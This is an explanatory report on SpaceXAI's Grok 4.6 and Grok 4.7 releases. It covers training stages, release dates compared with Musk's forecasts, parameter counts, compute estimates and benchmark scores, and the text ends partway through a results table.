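# SpaceXAI's release pace from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7

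## SpaceXAI, Grok and what a model release involves

Grok is a family of large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The chatbot that runs on these models is also called Grok. Both are made by SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. People use Grok through its own website and apps, inside the social network X and in Tesla cars, and software developers pay to call it from their own programs. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, 2026. It released Grok 4.7 40 days later, on September 21, and said it was built on a new and larger underlying network.

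The release dates of Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 are 40 days apart, but each marks the end of a long process, much of which can happen while customers are still using an earlier model. The dates therefore don't establish that SpaceXAI trained a new network, taught it to do useful work, tested it and put it on sale within 40 days, which would be very fast.

### From xAI to SpaceXSI

Musk founded the company as xAI in 2023. The first Grok reportedly took four months to build and came out in November 2023 for paying users of X, according to Zou's *xAI*, a company profile for the investment-research publisher Contrary. In March 2025 xAI bought X, which gave it a large audience and a constant supply of new posts.

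SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Musk aimed to use the deal to build data centers in space, Tamsut reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026). SpaceX confirmed the acquisition in a public statement, but the valuations come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They put SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, a fifth of the combined total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk owned both companies, so neither figure is a price that an outside buyer agreed to pay.

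At first xAI kept its name and became a subsidiary. In May Musk said that it would cease to exist as a separate company and that Grok and X would form SpaceX's AI division. The new name came in early July, five months after the merger, when the xAI account on X announced that it was now SpaceXAI, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). The paperwork seems to have lagged. The copyright line under the August announcement of Grok 4.6 still reads X.AI LLC, while the one under the September announcement of Grok 4.7 reads SpaceXAI LLC. (Website footers do go stale, so this is only a hint about the legal position.)

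The name SpaceXAI lasted about three months. On October 4 a user of X asked Musk about changing it to SpaceXSI, and Musk agreed. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) links the change to President Trump's push to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Musk gave no timetable, but the company renamed its X account SpaceX Super Intelligence on October 10. By October 22 it was using both SpaceXSI and SpaceX Super Intelligence in its publicity, for example in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026), a notice about a business partner program. An account called SpaceX Super Intelligence that posts about Grok in December 2026 therefore belongs to the company that made Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, both of which came out while it was called SpaceXAI.

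### Parameters, tokens and reasoning effort

A language model is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Engineers decide how many parameters to include when they design the network, and training sets their values. Later training changes the values but ordinarily doesn't change their count, so a model with more parameters than its predecessor is, with rare exceptions, a newly trained network. A larger network can store more patterns but needs more computation to read and write text, unless its designers make it use only some of its parameters at each step.

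Models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of a word in ordinary English. Companies bill by the token. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the announcement of the August model, lists prices that start at $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million tokens of output. At those prices, a programmer who asks Grok 4.6 to repair a fault would pay $2.60 if the model reads a million tokens of code and test results ($2.00) and writes 100,000 tokens ($0.60).

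The programmer may never see most of what the model writes in such a case. Before they answer, current models write out reasoning in which they try approaches, check results and drop what fails. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this they do, and its levels are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Higher effort usually improves answers to hard problems, but it takes longer and uses more output tokens. If a higher setting tripled the writing in the example to 300,000 tokens, the cost per task, which is what matters to a customer, would rise to $3.80 even though the price per token stayed the same.

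In September 2025 xAI released Grok 4 Fast, a model derived from Grok 4 that combined shorter reasoning with a lower price per token. According to Zou, xAI reported that Grok 4 Fast did about as well as Grok 4 on benchmarks with 40% fewer reasoning tokens, and that the cost of reaching the same performance fell by 98%. Shorter reasoning alone would have cut the cost to roughly 60% of the old level, so the price per token must have fallen about thirtyfold to bring it down to 2%.

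Effort also complicates comparisons between versions. The main results table in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) lists Grok 4.7, mostly at xhigh effort, beside Grok 4.6 at high effort. A gap between their scores could come from a better model, more reasoning or both.

### From base model to release

Work on a release begins with a base model, which engineers produce by training a network on a huge body of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

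This takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, by a common rule of thumb, where *N* is the number of parameters used for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Doubling the size of the network doubles the work even if the text stays the same, so the company needs more chips, faster chips or more time. The resulting network continues text well but follows instructions poorly. It may well respond to a question with a list of further questions, because such lists are common on the web.

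SpaceXAI's account of Grok 4.6 begins after this point, with what the company calls supplemental training and other developers call mid-training or continued pre-training. This stage usually uses the same next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. For Grok 4.6, the text included high-quality engineering data and passages written by other models on reasoning and advanced technical concepts. SpaceXAI also improved the optimizer, the rule that sets how far each parameter moves at each step. It said the run was longer than the one for Grok 4.5, the previous version, but didn't give the length of either.

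The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the network on examples of the behavior its makers want. For an agent, a model that takes many steps with tools, such as editing code and running it, each example is a trajectory, the full record of an attempt with its reasoning, actions and results. People used to write much of this material, but SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 produce it. Grok 4.5 worked at several levels of reasoning effort, on subjects from science to office work, and in several harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back). Automated checks run by models then filtered out the faulty trajectories.

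An older model can write examples day and night, far faster than any team of specialists. But this method makes each version depend on its predecessor, so SpaceXAI could not have prepared this part of Grok 4.6 until it had a good working copy of Grok 4.5.

In reinforcement learning, the network learns from its own attempts at tasks rather than from examples. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For example, if three of eight attempts at a programming task pass the tests, the average score is 0.375. One widely used method then strengthens the steps in each passing attempt with a weight of 0.625, its distance above the average, and weakens those in each failing attempt with a weight of 0.375. SpaceXAI did not name its method, but it listed some of the tasks for Grok 4.6, including office work, general coding, web development, computer-aided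 design and optimizing kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. Kernels suit this kind of training because a computer can time the optimized version and check that its output is still correct.

SpaceXAI also noticed that Grok 4.6 tested its own work more often on long tasks. The company did not trace this to any one training stage. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, since attempts in which the model catches its own mistakes tend to score higher.

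Long tasks also make training take more calendar time, because an attempt gets its final score only when it ends. If every round of practice had to wait for attempts lasting six hours, a company could fit in four rounds a day, or 160 in 40 days, however many chips it owned. Engineers ease this limit by updating the network from attempts that finish early, but they can't remove it entirely. SpaceXAI wrote that it trained Grok 4.7 with a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted toward problems that take many hours, but it didn't make clear whether those are hours for the model or for a person.

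Before release, the company tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. These safeguards typically combine training to refuse dangerous requests with separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. A filter strict enough to stop every would-be hacker would also stop professionals who fix security holes, work that SpaceXAI said Grok 4.6 should help with. The company called its pre-release testing its widest ever and said that it and outside parties were also testing the model extensively after release. Testing can delay a release, both because the tests take time and because a bad result may mean more training.

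To deploy a model, the company loads the finished parameters onto servers, sets a price and gives customers access. On August 12, Grok 4.6 became available in the coding tools Cursor and Grok Build, through SpaceXAI's programming interface, and through resellers such as OpenRouter. A faster variant cost twice as much. For the first week, users of the two coding tools got double their normal allowance.

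SpaceXAI gave no start or end date for any of the training stages in that announcement, which is the main reason for caution about the 40 days. Stages of different models can overlap, since one group of chips can train the next base model while another runs reinforcement learning on the current one. If two models each took five months to make and were started 40 days apart, they would also come out 40 days apart. A short release interval may therefore reflect quick training, several projects running in parallel, or a decision to ship each model as soon as it was ready. Using one model to write examples for the next limits the overlap in fine-tuning but not in base model training, which can be well under way before the previous model is finished.

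### What a version number leaves open

The work behind Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 differed, although each release raised the version number by 0.1. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI described further supplemental training, regenerated fine-tuning examples and a wide range of reinforcement learning tasks, and wrote that the model "builds on" Grok 4.5. That wording fits a model that started from Grok 4.5's base, although the company did not say so in the announcement. For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI said that the base model was new and larger.

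Earlier Grok version numbers were no more regular. In Zou's history, Grok 1.5 scored 50.6% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, up from its predecessor's 23.9%. The version number rose by 0.5. Grok 4.1 kept the reasoning performance of Grok 4 and mainly improved style and emotional tone. Grok 4 Fast cut costs drastically but kept the number 4. No outside body sets a standard for these labels, so a company can choose whatever suits its marketing.

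A new base model does not always bring a bigger improvement than more post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow it. Post-training can itself be an enormous undertaking. For example, xAI trained Grok 4 with large-scale reinforcement learning on Colossus, its cluster of about 200,000 AI chips. A new base model may also start out with flaws that were removed from the older one over several rounds of refinement. Testing is needed to show how much better the resulting model is.

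Three questions remain about Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7. How quickly did SpaceXAI release them, counting from the day customers could use each model, and how did those dates compare with the ones Musk had announced? What changed between the two models in training, capabilities and running costs? Why did SpaceXAI move at that pace when it could have held the larger model back for a bigger launch?

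## Release dates and the dates Musk announced

SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* (2026), a dated list of changes to its programming interface (API), confirm the August 12 and September 21 dates on the two launch posts. SiliconANGLE also published *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) on the evening of August 12. Earlier versions are harder to date because some of them reached people in stages.

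"The release of Grok 4.5", for example, could mean any of four dates, spread over more than three weeks. On June 28 Musk announced that the model had entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The public release came on July 8 in Cursor, Grok Build and the company's developer console, but not in the European Union, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). European developers got it on July 17. The mobile apps followed the API by about two weeks, according to *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*, tbreak's preview of the next two models.

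### Seven versions in 14 months

API dates are the most consistent basis for comparison because they mark the day developers in general could start using a model. The intervals below run from one API release to the next, except that those involving Grok 4.3 use its reported launch date, because the release notes don't list it.

| Version | Beta | Public release | API release | Days since previous version |
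|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | – | July 9, 2025 | July 9, 2025 | – |
| Grok 4.1 | – | November 2025 | November 19, 2025 (4.1 Fast) | 133 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 17, 2026 (reported) | – | March 10, 2026 | 111 |
| Grok 4.3 | – | April 30, 2026 (reported) | – | 51 |
| Grok 4.5 | June 28, 2026 (private) | July 8, 2026 | July 8, 2026 (EU: July 17) | 69 |
| Grok 4.6 | – | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | 35 |
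| Grok 4.7 | – | September 21, 2026 | September 21, 2026 | 40 |
| Grok 4.8 | Several versions in testing | Not out by December 6, 2026 | Not out by December 6, 2026 | 76 so far |

xAI introduced Grok 4 in an hourlong demonstration, which Axios described in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The April date comes from *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026), a notice from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models.

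The Grok 4.20 beta has the least certain release date. Grok 4.3 came 72 days after the beta's reported date of February 17, or 51 days after the API release in March. Grok 4.5 followed 69 days after Grok 4.3. By either count, both gaps were longer than the next two, which were 35 and 40 days.

The gaps between releases also depend on which models are counted. In May 2026 the company opened early access to Grok Build 0.1, a model trained for programming. Including it splits the 69 days before Grok 4.5 into gaps of 19 and 50 days. Artificial Analysis compared Grok 4.3 with a model labeled "Grok 4.20 0309 v2", which appears to be a revision of the March model under the same version number. Grok 4 Fast had also come out without a new number. Counting only numbered versions therefore understates how often the company changed its models, more so in the earlier part of the record than in the summer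 of 2026.

Grok 4.7 came out 439 days and six versions after Grok 4, an average of 73 days per version, whichever dates one uses for the versions in between. The two summer intervals were about half that average.

### A plan for a model every month

Musk had promised this pace in his June 28 post about the private beta, saying the company would release new models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, Prokerala reported. Early on July 8, he wrote that the public would get Grok 4.5 on July 9, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), but SpaceXAI released it later on July 8.

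On July 28, Musk said Grok 4.6 would launch around August 7 and Grok 4.7 would follow weeks later, according to Mullick (2026) in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*. The tbreak preview quotes Musk as saying "a few weeks" for the second gap, which it takes to mean late August or early September. It also jokes that "around August 7" might turn out to be August 14. Grok 4.6 launched on August 12, five days after the date Musk gave.

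Musk's next estimate, that Grok 4.7 should be ready in three to four weeks, appears in Newsquawk's market alert *SpaceX (SPCX) CEO Musk says Grok 4.7 is significantly better than 4.6*. The alert is undated. Musk apparently made the estimate on August 12, the day Grok 4.6 came out, which would put Grok 4.7 between September 2 and September 9. If he made it later in August, he missed by less than the table below shows.

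On September 2, Musk gave a firmer date, saying Grok 4.7 would come out in ten days, or about September 12, according to *马斯克预告Grok 4.7* (2026) from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* pointed out that this would be "just one month after its predecessor". That was true of the plan, but the actual gap was 40 days, nine days longer than a month.

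| Musk's statement | Version | Date it implied | Actual release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2025 | Grok 4.20 | About December 29 to January 5 | March 10 (API) | About 64 to 71 days late |
| July 8, 2026 | Grok 4.5 | July 9 | July 8 | 1 day early |
| July 28 | Grok 4.6 | About August 7 | August 12 | 5 days late |
| About August 12 | Grok 4.7 | September 2 to 9 | September 21 | 12 to 19 days late |
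| September 2 | Grok 4.7 | About September 12 | September 21 | 9 days late |

The first row is from Çelebi (2025), *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks*. Grok 4.20 was about six or seven weeks late, even if the reported February beta counts as its release. An early version had already competed anonymously in Alpha Arena, a stock-trading simulation, so the delay was not for lack of a working model. Evidently, the company can have a working model for months before it is willing to sell it.

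By that standard the summer delays were small, but they look larger relative to the length of each forecast. Musk said Grok 4.6 would arrive in ten days, and it took 15. He also said ten days for Grok 4.7, and it took 19. The earlier estimate was 21 to 28 days, and the wait was 40 days. In all three cases, the wait was 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as he had said.

The missed target dates also show the pace SpaceXAI was aiming for. Grok 4.6 was due on August 7, 30 days after Grok 4.5, and came out five days late. Grok 4.7 was due on September 12, 31 days after Grok 4.6 came out, and was nine days late. Both target intervals match the promise of June 28 almost to the day, so the short gaps were planned rather than coincidental. Musk had announced Grok 4.7 and its size 15 days before Grok 4.6 came out and 55 days before Grok 4.7 did, which suggests that work on both was under way by late July.

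SpaceXAI did worse on the other half of the promise, which was to train each model from scratch. Of the versions released after Grok 4.5, it described only Grok 4.7 as having a new base model.

### The late fault in Grok 4.7

Musk postponed Grok 4.7 at the last moment. The news reached China on the morning of September 12, still the evening of September 11 in the United States. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026), he said the model gave up too early on hard problems, probably because the team had set the penalty on long responses too high during reinforcement learning, and that it needed a few more days. 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) adds that the model was also failing to check its own work rigorously.

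A length penalty exists because output tokens cost money. Without one, a model in reinforcement learning may learn to write at great length for a small gain in accuracy. The simplest version subtracts a charge from the score of each attempt:

reward = *s* − *λL*

Here *s* is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure, *L* is the length of the attempt in tens of thousands of tokens, and *λ* is the penalty per 10,000 tokens. SpaceXAI has not published its formula, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

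If a model solves a hard task 60% of the time by writing 80,000 tokens, and *λ* is 0.1, a serious attempt earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average. Quitting after 5,000 tokens earns −0.05, so training makes quitting more likely. An easy task that the model solves 95% of the time in 10,000 tokens still earns 0.85, so a fault like this is easy to miss in tests on short problems.

Training also discourages checking for the same reason. Suppose another 20,000 tokens of checking would raise the chance of success on the hard task from 60% to 70%. The check would add 0.1 to the expected score, but the extra tokens would subtract 0.2. With *λ* cut to 0.02, the serious attempt scores 0.44 on average, quitting scores −0.01, and the extra tokens for the check subtract only 0.04. A badly chosen *λ* can therefore produce both of the faults Musk described.

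Correcting the number does not repair the finished model, because the model has already learned to quit. The team has to train it further with the corrected number or repeat part of the run from an earlier saved copy. SpaceXAI didn't say which it did. The "few more days" became nine, and the launch post of September 21 described Grok 4.7 as working longer on difficult tasks and checking its work more carefully than Grok 4.6. That description is consistent with a successful repair, but the post doesn't compare the released model with the one Musk held back.

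The delay is some evidence that SpaceXAI wasn't releasing models purely by the calendar. It had a nearly finished model, a public deadline and a promise of monthly releases, but it still let the deadline pass to fix a fault. The delay doesn't show how patient it would have been with a problem that needed two months of work, which it soon faced with Grok 4.8.

### No Grok 4.8 by December 6

In mid-September, the monthly plan still looked feasible. According to Phoenix, Musk said on September 14, a week before Grok 4.7 came out, that Grok 4.8 would finish its base training that week and then start reinforcement learning. At the previous pace, Grok 4.8 would have come out at the end of October and another model in early December.

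SpaceXAI released no new text model in October, though its release notes for that month include a new voice model and controls for moderating content. The notes, last updated on November 13, list no main text model newer than Grok 4.7.

On November 10 Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). In September he had expected that step within days, so it may have slipped by as much as seven weeks, depending on when it began. One reason he gave was that engineers had replaced JAX, a library for training neural networks, and SGLang, a program for running finished ones, with the company's own systems in C and C++. They had also extensively revised the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Musk said that the model's test scores were rising but that its current state did not impress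 him.

Musk planned to give limited access later that week to users of Grok Bot, the company's AI assistant for longer-running work. After one or two weeks of polishing, a wider release would have come around the end of November. Schock (2026) noted in *Grok 4.8* that this window had passed too. He was writing on December 6, when Grok 4.7 was still the newest text model. Schock also described a rumor of a launch on December 9, based on a faint figure 9 in the corner of a teaser image. His article relies mainly on a single website and on Musk's posts, but a few hours later the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 also described Grok 4.8 as unreleased, reporting in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) that several versions were still in beta.

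Grok 4.7 had been out for 76 days by December 6, one day longer than the two summer intervals combined and close to the average interval of 73 days for the whole series. The monthly pace lasted for two intervals, July to August and August to September, and then stopped.

The rewrite may explain some of this contrast. It took about six to eight months, according to Phoenix, so much of it must have overlapped with the releases of Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. SpaceXAI then chose to make Grok 4.8 both a larger model and the first one built with the new software. If that delayed Grok 4.8, later models may come faster, since the rewrite won't need to be repeated. Musk expects the benefits of the new software to come gradually, but no release has yet tested that.

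Grok 5, the next full version, is even later. In late 2025 the plan was to release it in the first quarter of 2026. On November 10, 2026, Musk said it might take another two or three months, which would mean a release between January 10 and February 10, 2027. If he is as optimistic about Grok 5 as he was about Grok 4.6 and 4.7, it will come out between early February and early May. Grok 4.20 took more than three times as long as he said, so Grok 5 could come out even later than that.

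## What was disclosed about size and training

When SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7, it wrote in the launch post that the model had "a new, larger base model" than Grok 4.6, but it did not give a size. The figure in circulation comes from Musk, who posted on X on July 28 that Grok 4.6 would have 1.5 trillion parameters and Grok 4.7 would have 2.1 trillion, an increase of 40%.

Many outlets carried these figures, including Mullick, tbreak and, in Chinese, IT之家 in *马斯克：Grok 4.6将于8月7日发布，几周后推出2.1万亿参数Grok 4.7* (2026), but they were all reporting the same post and so amount to one source. Musk also gave the 2.1 trillion figure in another post, which 凤凰网 reproduced on September 2.

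The smaller number has better support. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published with the August model, places Grok 4.6 in the company's "1.5T-scale model family". Musk is the only source for the larger number. His release dates were usually too optimistic, but engineers fix a parameter count before the first stage of training begins, so by late July he was describing an existing design, not making a forecast. The launch post's "larger" is consistent with his number but doesn't confirm it.

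Both figures are rounded, so the percentage increase is approximate. If 1.5 was rounded from a number between 1.45 and 1.55, and 2.1 from one between 2.05 and 2.15, the true increase is between 32% and 48%.

### Grok 4.6 was the same size as Grok 4.5

Grok 4.6 was the same size as Grok 4.5, despite reports that it was larger. The clearest evidence is the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires companies to publish for their general-purpose models. Maynard explains this requirement in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. The August version of SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists the new model as "Grok 4.6 (fine-tuning of Grok 4.5)" and states that the company developed it from a Grok 4.5 checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's parameters. Further training ordinarily doesn't change the number of parameters.

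The July version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), has "Not applicable" under models that Grok 4.5 depends on. So Grok 4.5 had its own base, which Grok 4.6 inherited. The pretraining data for both models also ends in January 2026, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and the card for Grok 4.6.

The confusion may date from July. A week before Musk gave the sizes, the car-accessories seller Basenor discussed Grok's "next 2T run" in a blog post, and readers could easily have assumed that the next run meant the next release. SiliconANGLE correctly reported on launch day that the engineers had spent more time training the existing model.

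The European form doesn't identify which checkpoint, or saved copy, of Grok 4.5 the engineers used. It could have been one from before Grok 4.5 learned to follow instructions, or the finished product. The first seems more likely, since SpaceXAI wrote that the supplemental training gave the model a stronger foundation for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed. The number of parameters was the same either way.

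### What changed in each upgrade

The two upgrades therefore changed different parts of the process. The table compares what SpaceXAI disclosed about each stage.

| Stage | From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 | From Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Same base, about 1.5 trillion parameters | New base, 2.1 trillion parameters according to Musk |
| Supplemental training | Longer run, new data, improved optimizer | Not described in the launch post |
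| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples regenerated by Grok 4.5, then filtered | Not described in the launch post |
| Reinforcement learning | Wide range of agentic tasks | Longer run on harder tasks, many of them lasting hours |
| Newest data | January 2026 for the base, June 2026 for supplemental training | Not given in the launch post |

According to the Grok 4.6 model card, the supplemental training included anonymized records of people working in Cursor, the coding tool that SpaceX has since acquired. The launch post left this out. Such records are useful because they show how a job was done as well as its result, including what the programmer asked for, which files the model opened, which edits the programmer kept and which ones needed another attempt. Finished code on the public web contains little of this information.

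SpaceXAI changed its reinforcement learning in both upgrades. For Grok 4.5, The Decoder reported, the training covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly in software engineering, with automated scoring. Grok 4.6 trained on a wider mix that included office work and computer-aided design. For Grok 4.7, the emphasis shifted to harder and longer tasks. SpaceXAI also trained Grok 4.7 to work natively in the Grok Bot harness, which lets the model divide a job among several agents that work in parallel and check each other's results (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

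According to The Decoder, the company had already built an asynchronous training system for such long attempts with Grok 4.5. Some machines could continue an attempt while others kept updating the network.

A drawback of this method is that the network learns from attempts made by older versions of itself. If an attempt takes six hours and the network changes every 20 minutes, the network has been updated 18 times by the time the attempt has a score. A common correction weights each step by how likely the current version is to choose the same action, relative to the old version. If the old version chose an action with probability 0.2 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.3, the step counts 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 times as much. Engineers usually cap this ratio because a few very large values can destabilize training. Attempts at longer tasks are more out of date by the time they are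 scored, so the shift toward many-hour problems in Grok 4.7 was harder to manage than a simple increase in practice time.

Grok 4.7 may also have been trained on SpaceX's own engineering records, but the evidence is thin. According to Basenor's *Musk*, the company planned to use data from its Dragon, Starship and Starlink programs in the supplemental training of the 2-trillion-parameter run. The plan excluded anything covered by ITAR, the US rules that restrict foreigners' access to defense and space technology, which would rule out much of the material on engines and guidance. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026), published in Fortune on August 14, reports that Musk told SpaceX employees to think of themselves as parents of an AI that trains on company data. The Grok 4.7 launch post doesn't mention SpaceX data. Grok 4.6's supplemental training also included "high-quality engineering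 data", but SpaceXAI didn't say where it came from.

Grok 4.6 kept its predecessor's base, so any improvement in its scores must come from the later stages of training or from how the company ran the tests. Grok 4.7 got a new base and a new reinforcement learning run at the same time, so its scores alone cannot show how much each contributed. Deutscher reports that SpaceX credits the model's performance to the new base, which may be correct. Separating the two effects would require scores for the larger base with the old reinforcement learning run, or for the smaller base with the new one, and the company has published neither.

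### How the training runs overlapped

Grok 4.7, a larger model, could follow Grok 4.6 within 40 days because most of the work on it was done earlier. It was already in training when Grok 4.6 came out. These are the known dates for the two networks, all in 2026:

| Date | 1.5-trillion network (Grok 4.5 and 4.6) | 2.1-trillion network (Grok 4.7) |
|---|---|---|
| January | Pretraining data ends | – |
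| May (reported) | Pretraining finishes | – |
| June | Newest data for Grok 4.6's supplemental training | – |
| June 28 | Grok 4.5 is in private testing | – |
| July 8 | Grok 4.5 comes out | – |
| July 21 | – | Basenor describes plans for the run's supplemental training |
| July 28 | Musk gives the size of Grok 4.6 | Musk gives the size of Grok 4.7 |
| August 12 | Grok 4.6 comes out | Already in training |
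| September 11 | – | Musk delays the model over a fault from reinforcement learning |
| September 21 | – | Grok 4.7 comes out |

The May date is the least certain of these, but it is consistent with the others. Pretraining can't have ended before the January data was included, and it must have ended well before June 28, when people at SpaceX and Tesla were using the finished model.

The dates also allow a rough estimate of when Grok 4.7's pretraining ended. If pretraining for Grok 4.5 finished in May, the company took between 38 and 68 days after that to release the model publicly. Counting back the same number of days from September 21 puts the end of Grok 4.7's pretraining between July 15 and August 14. Its reinforcement learning run was longer, which suggests that pretraining ended early in that range or before it. On this estimate, the new base was complete or nearly complete by the time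 customers first saw Grok 4.6.

Musk's remarks support this. Around August 12 he called Grok 4.7 significantly better than Grok 4.6, which he could hardly have judged without a working version. A month later, the reinforcement learning had gone far enough for the team to notice that the model gave up too early on hard problems.

Grok 4.8 followed the same pattern. Its base training was nearly finished by mid-September, while one earlier version of Grok was on sale and another was being fixed.

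This overlap requires enough chips to run several jobs at once. Deutscher notes that SpaceX has multiple AI data centers, but SpaceXAI hasn't said how it divided them between the two models.

SpaceXAI also released new base models less often than new versions. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, the two releases that introduced new base models, came out 75 days apart.

### How much more computation the larger base needed

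The 6 × *N* × *D* rule can be used to estimate how much more computation the extra size might have required, where *N* is the number of parameters used per token and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the network reads the token, and working out how to correct the parameter afterward takes about four more operations.

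Suppose that both networks use all their parameters for every token and that both read 10 trillion tokens. Then the older base needs

6 × 1.5 trillion × 10 trillion = 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations,

and the newer one needs

6 × 2.1 trillion × 10 trillion = 12.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The second figure is 40% higher than the first. That percentage would be the same for 20 trillion tokens or 50 trillion, provided that both networks were trained on the same amount of text.

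That proviso is the weak point, because SpaceXAI hasn't disclosed the amount for either model. In the European form it ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. This top band has no upper limit, so a company with 11 trillion tokens would tick the same box as one with 100 trillion. Maynard found that such bands often group very different models together.

The share of parameters in use is also unknown. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion, about 4%, for any one token. If the older Grok base also used 4%, its *N* would be 60 billion, and the total in the example would fall by a factor of 25, from 9.0 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁴. The 40% increase would still hold if the newer base used the same share, but a team designing a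 model from scratch can change the share too.

| Assumption about the newer base | Parameters used per token | Training text | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share in use, same text | +40% | No change | +40% |
| Same share in use, 40% more text | +40% | +40% | +96% |
| Same share in use, 30% less text | +40% | −30% | −2% |
| Share falls from 6% to 4%, same text | −7% | No change | −7% |

All four cases are compatible with what SpaceXAI and Musk have disclosed. The second would have nearly doubled the cost, but it is a natural choice for a company that wants the most from a larger network, since larger networks generally benefit from more text. The fourth would have let Musk announce a bigger number at a slightly lower cost than before.

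None of these cases includes reinforcement learning, which the rule doesn't cover well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes enormous amounts of text before it learns from it, and the amount depends on the number and length of its attempts. SpaceXAI said the run for Grok 4.7 was longer than the previous one but didn't give a length for either.

Outside estimates don't provide the missing information. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind large models, estimated the resources used to train Grok 4 in 2025, but warned that its figures depended largely on xAI's public statements, which were often vague.

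The rule does help estimate how long pretraining took. If pretraining for the older base began in early February, just after its data cutoff, and ended in May, it lasted about three to four months. The start date is an assumption, since engineers can begin a run and add newer text later. With 40% more work on the same chips, the newer base would have needed about four to five and a half months. To finish pretraining within 40 days, SpaceXAI would have needed three to four times the computing power, and that would have left no time for reinforcement learning or testing.

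### What a parameter count can show

A parameter count is good evidence of how much memory a network needs, because even a network that uses few of its parameters at a time has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte per parameter, a common format for running large models, the older network takes up 1.5 terabytes and the newer one 2.1. On chips with 288 gigabytes each, a single copy needs at least six chips for the older network and eight for the newer one, not counting the memory needed for customers' text.

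This helps to explain why Musk, in his other post on the size, wrote that Grok 4.7 would be slightly slower to serve than Grok 4.6. He said it would be better in every other respect and would use tokens more efficiently. In the launch post, however, SpaceXAI advertised the same price and speed as Grok 4.6. Its engineers may have sped up the software in the meantime, or the company may have given each customer more hardware and accepted a lower margin. If each token did cost 40% more to produce, Grok 4.7 would have to use about 29% fewer tokens per task to keep the company's cost per task the same.

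The parameter count is much weaker evidence about ability. Grok 4.6 scored five points higher than Grok 4.5 on the Intelligence Index, according to SpaceXAI, without any increase in size. The older Grok 4 is a stronger example. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists that July 2025 model at 1.7 trillion parameters. xAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, so the number may be wrong. If it is roughly right, Grok 4.6 was smaller than a model 13 months older, and SpaceXAI still called Grok 4.6 the most capable model it had made.

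## SpaceXAI's own tests of capability and safety

SpaceXAI's launch post for Grok 4.7 has a table of seven tests, and Grok 4.7 beats Grok 4.6 on all of them. The table also includes two rival models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | Task | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Long coding jobs like those programmers do in Cursor | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
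| DeepSWE v1.1 | Reading a codebase and writing a change that passes automated checks | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
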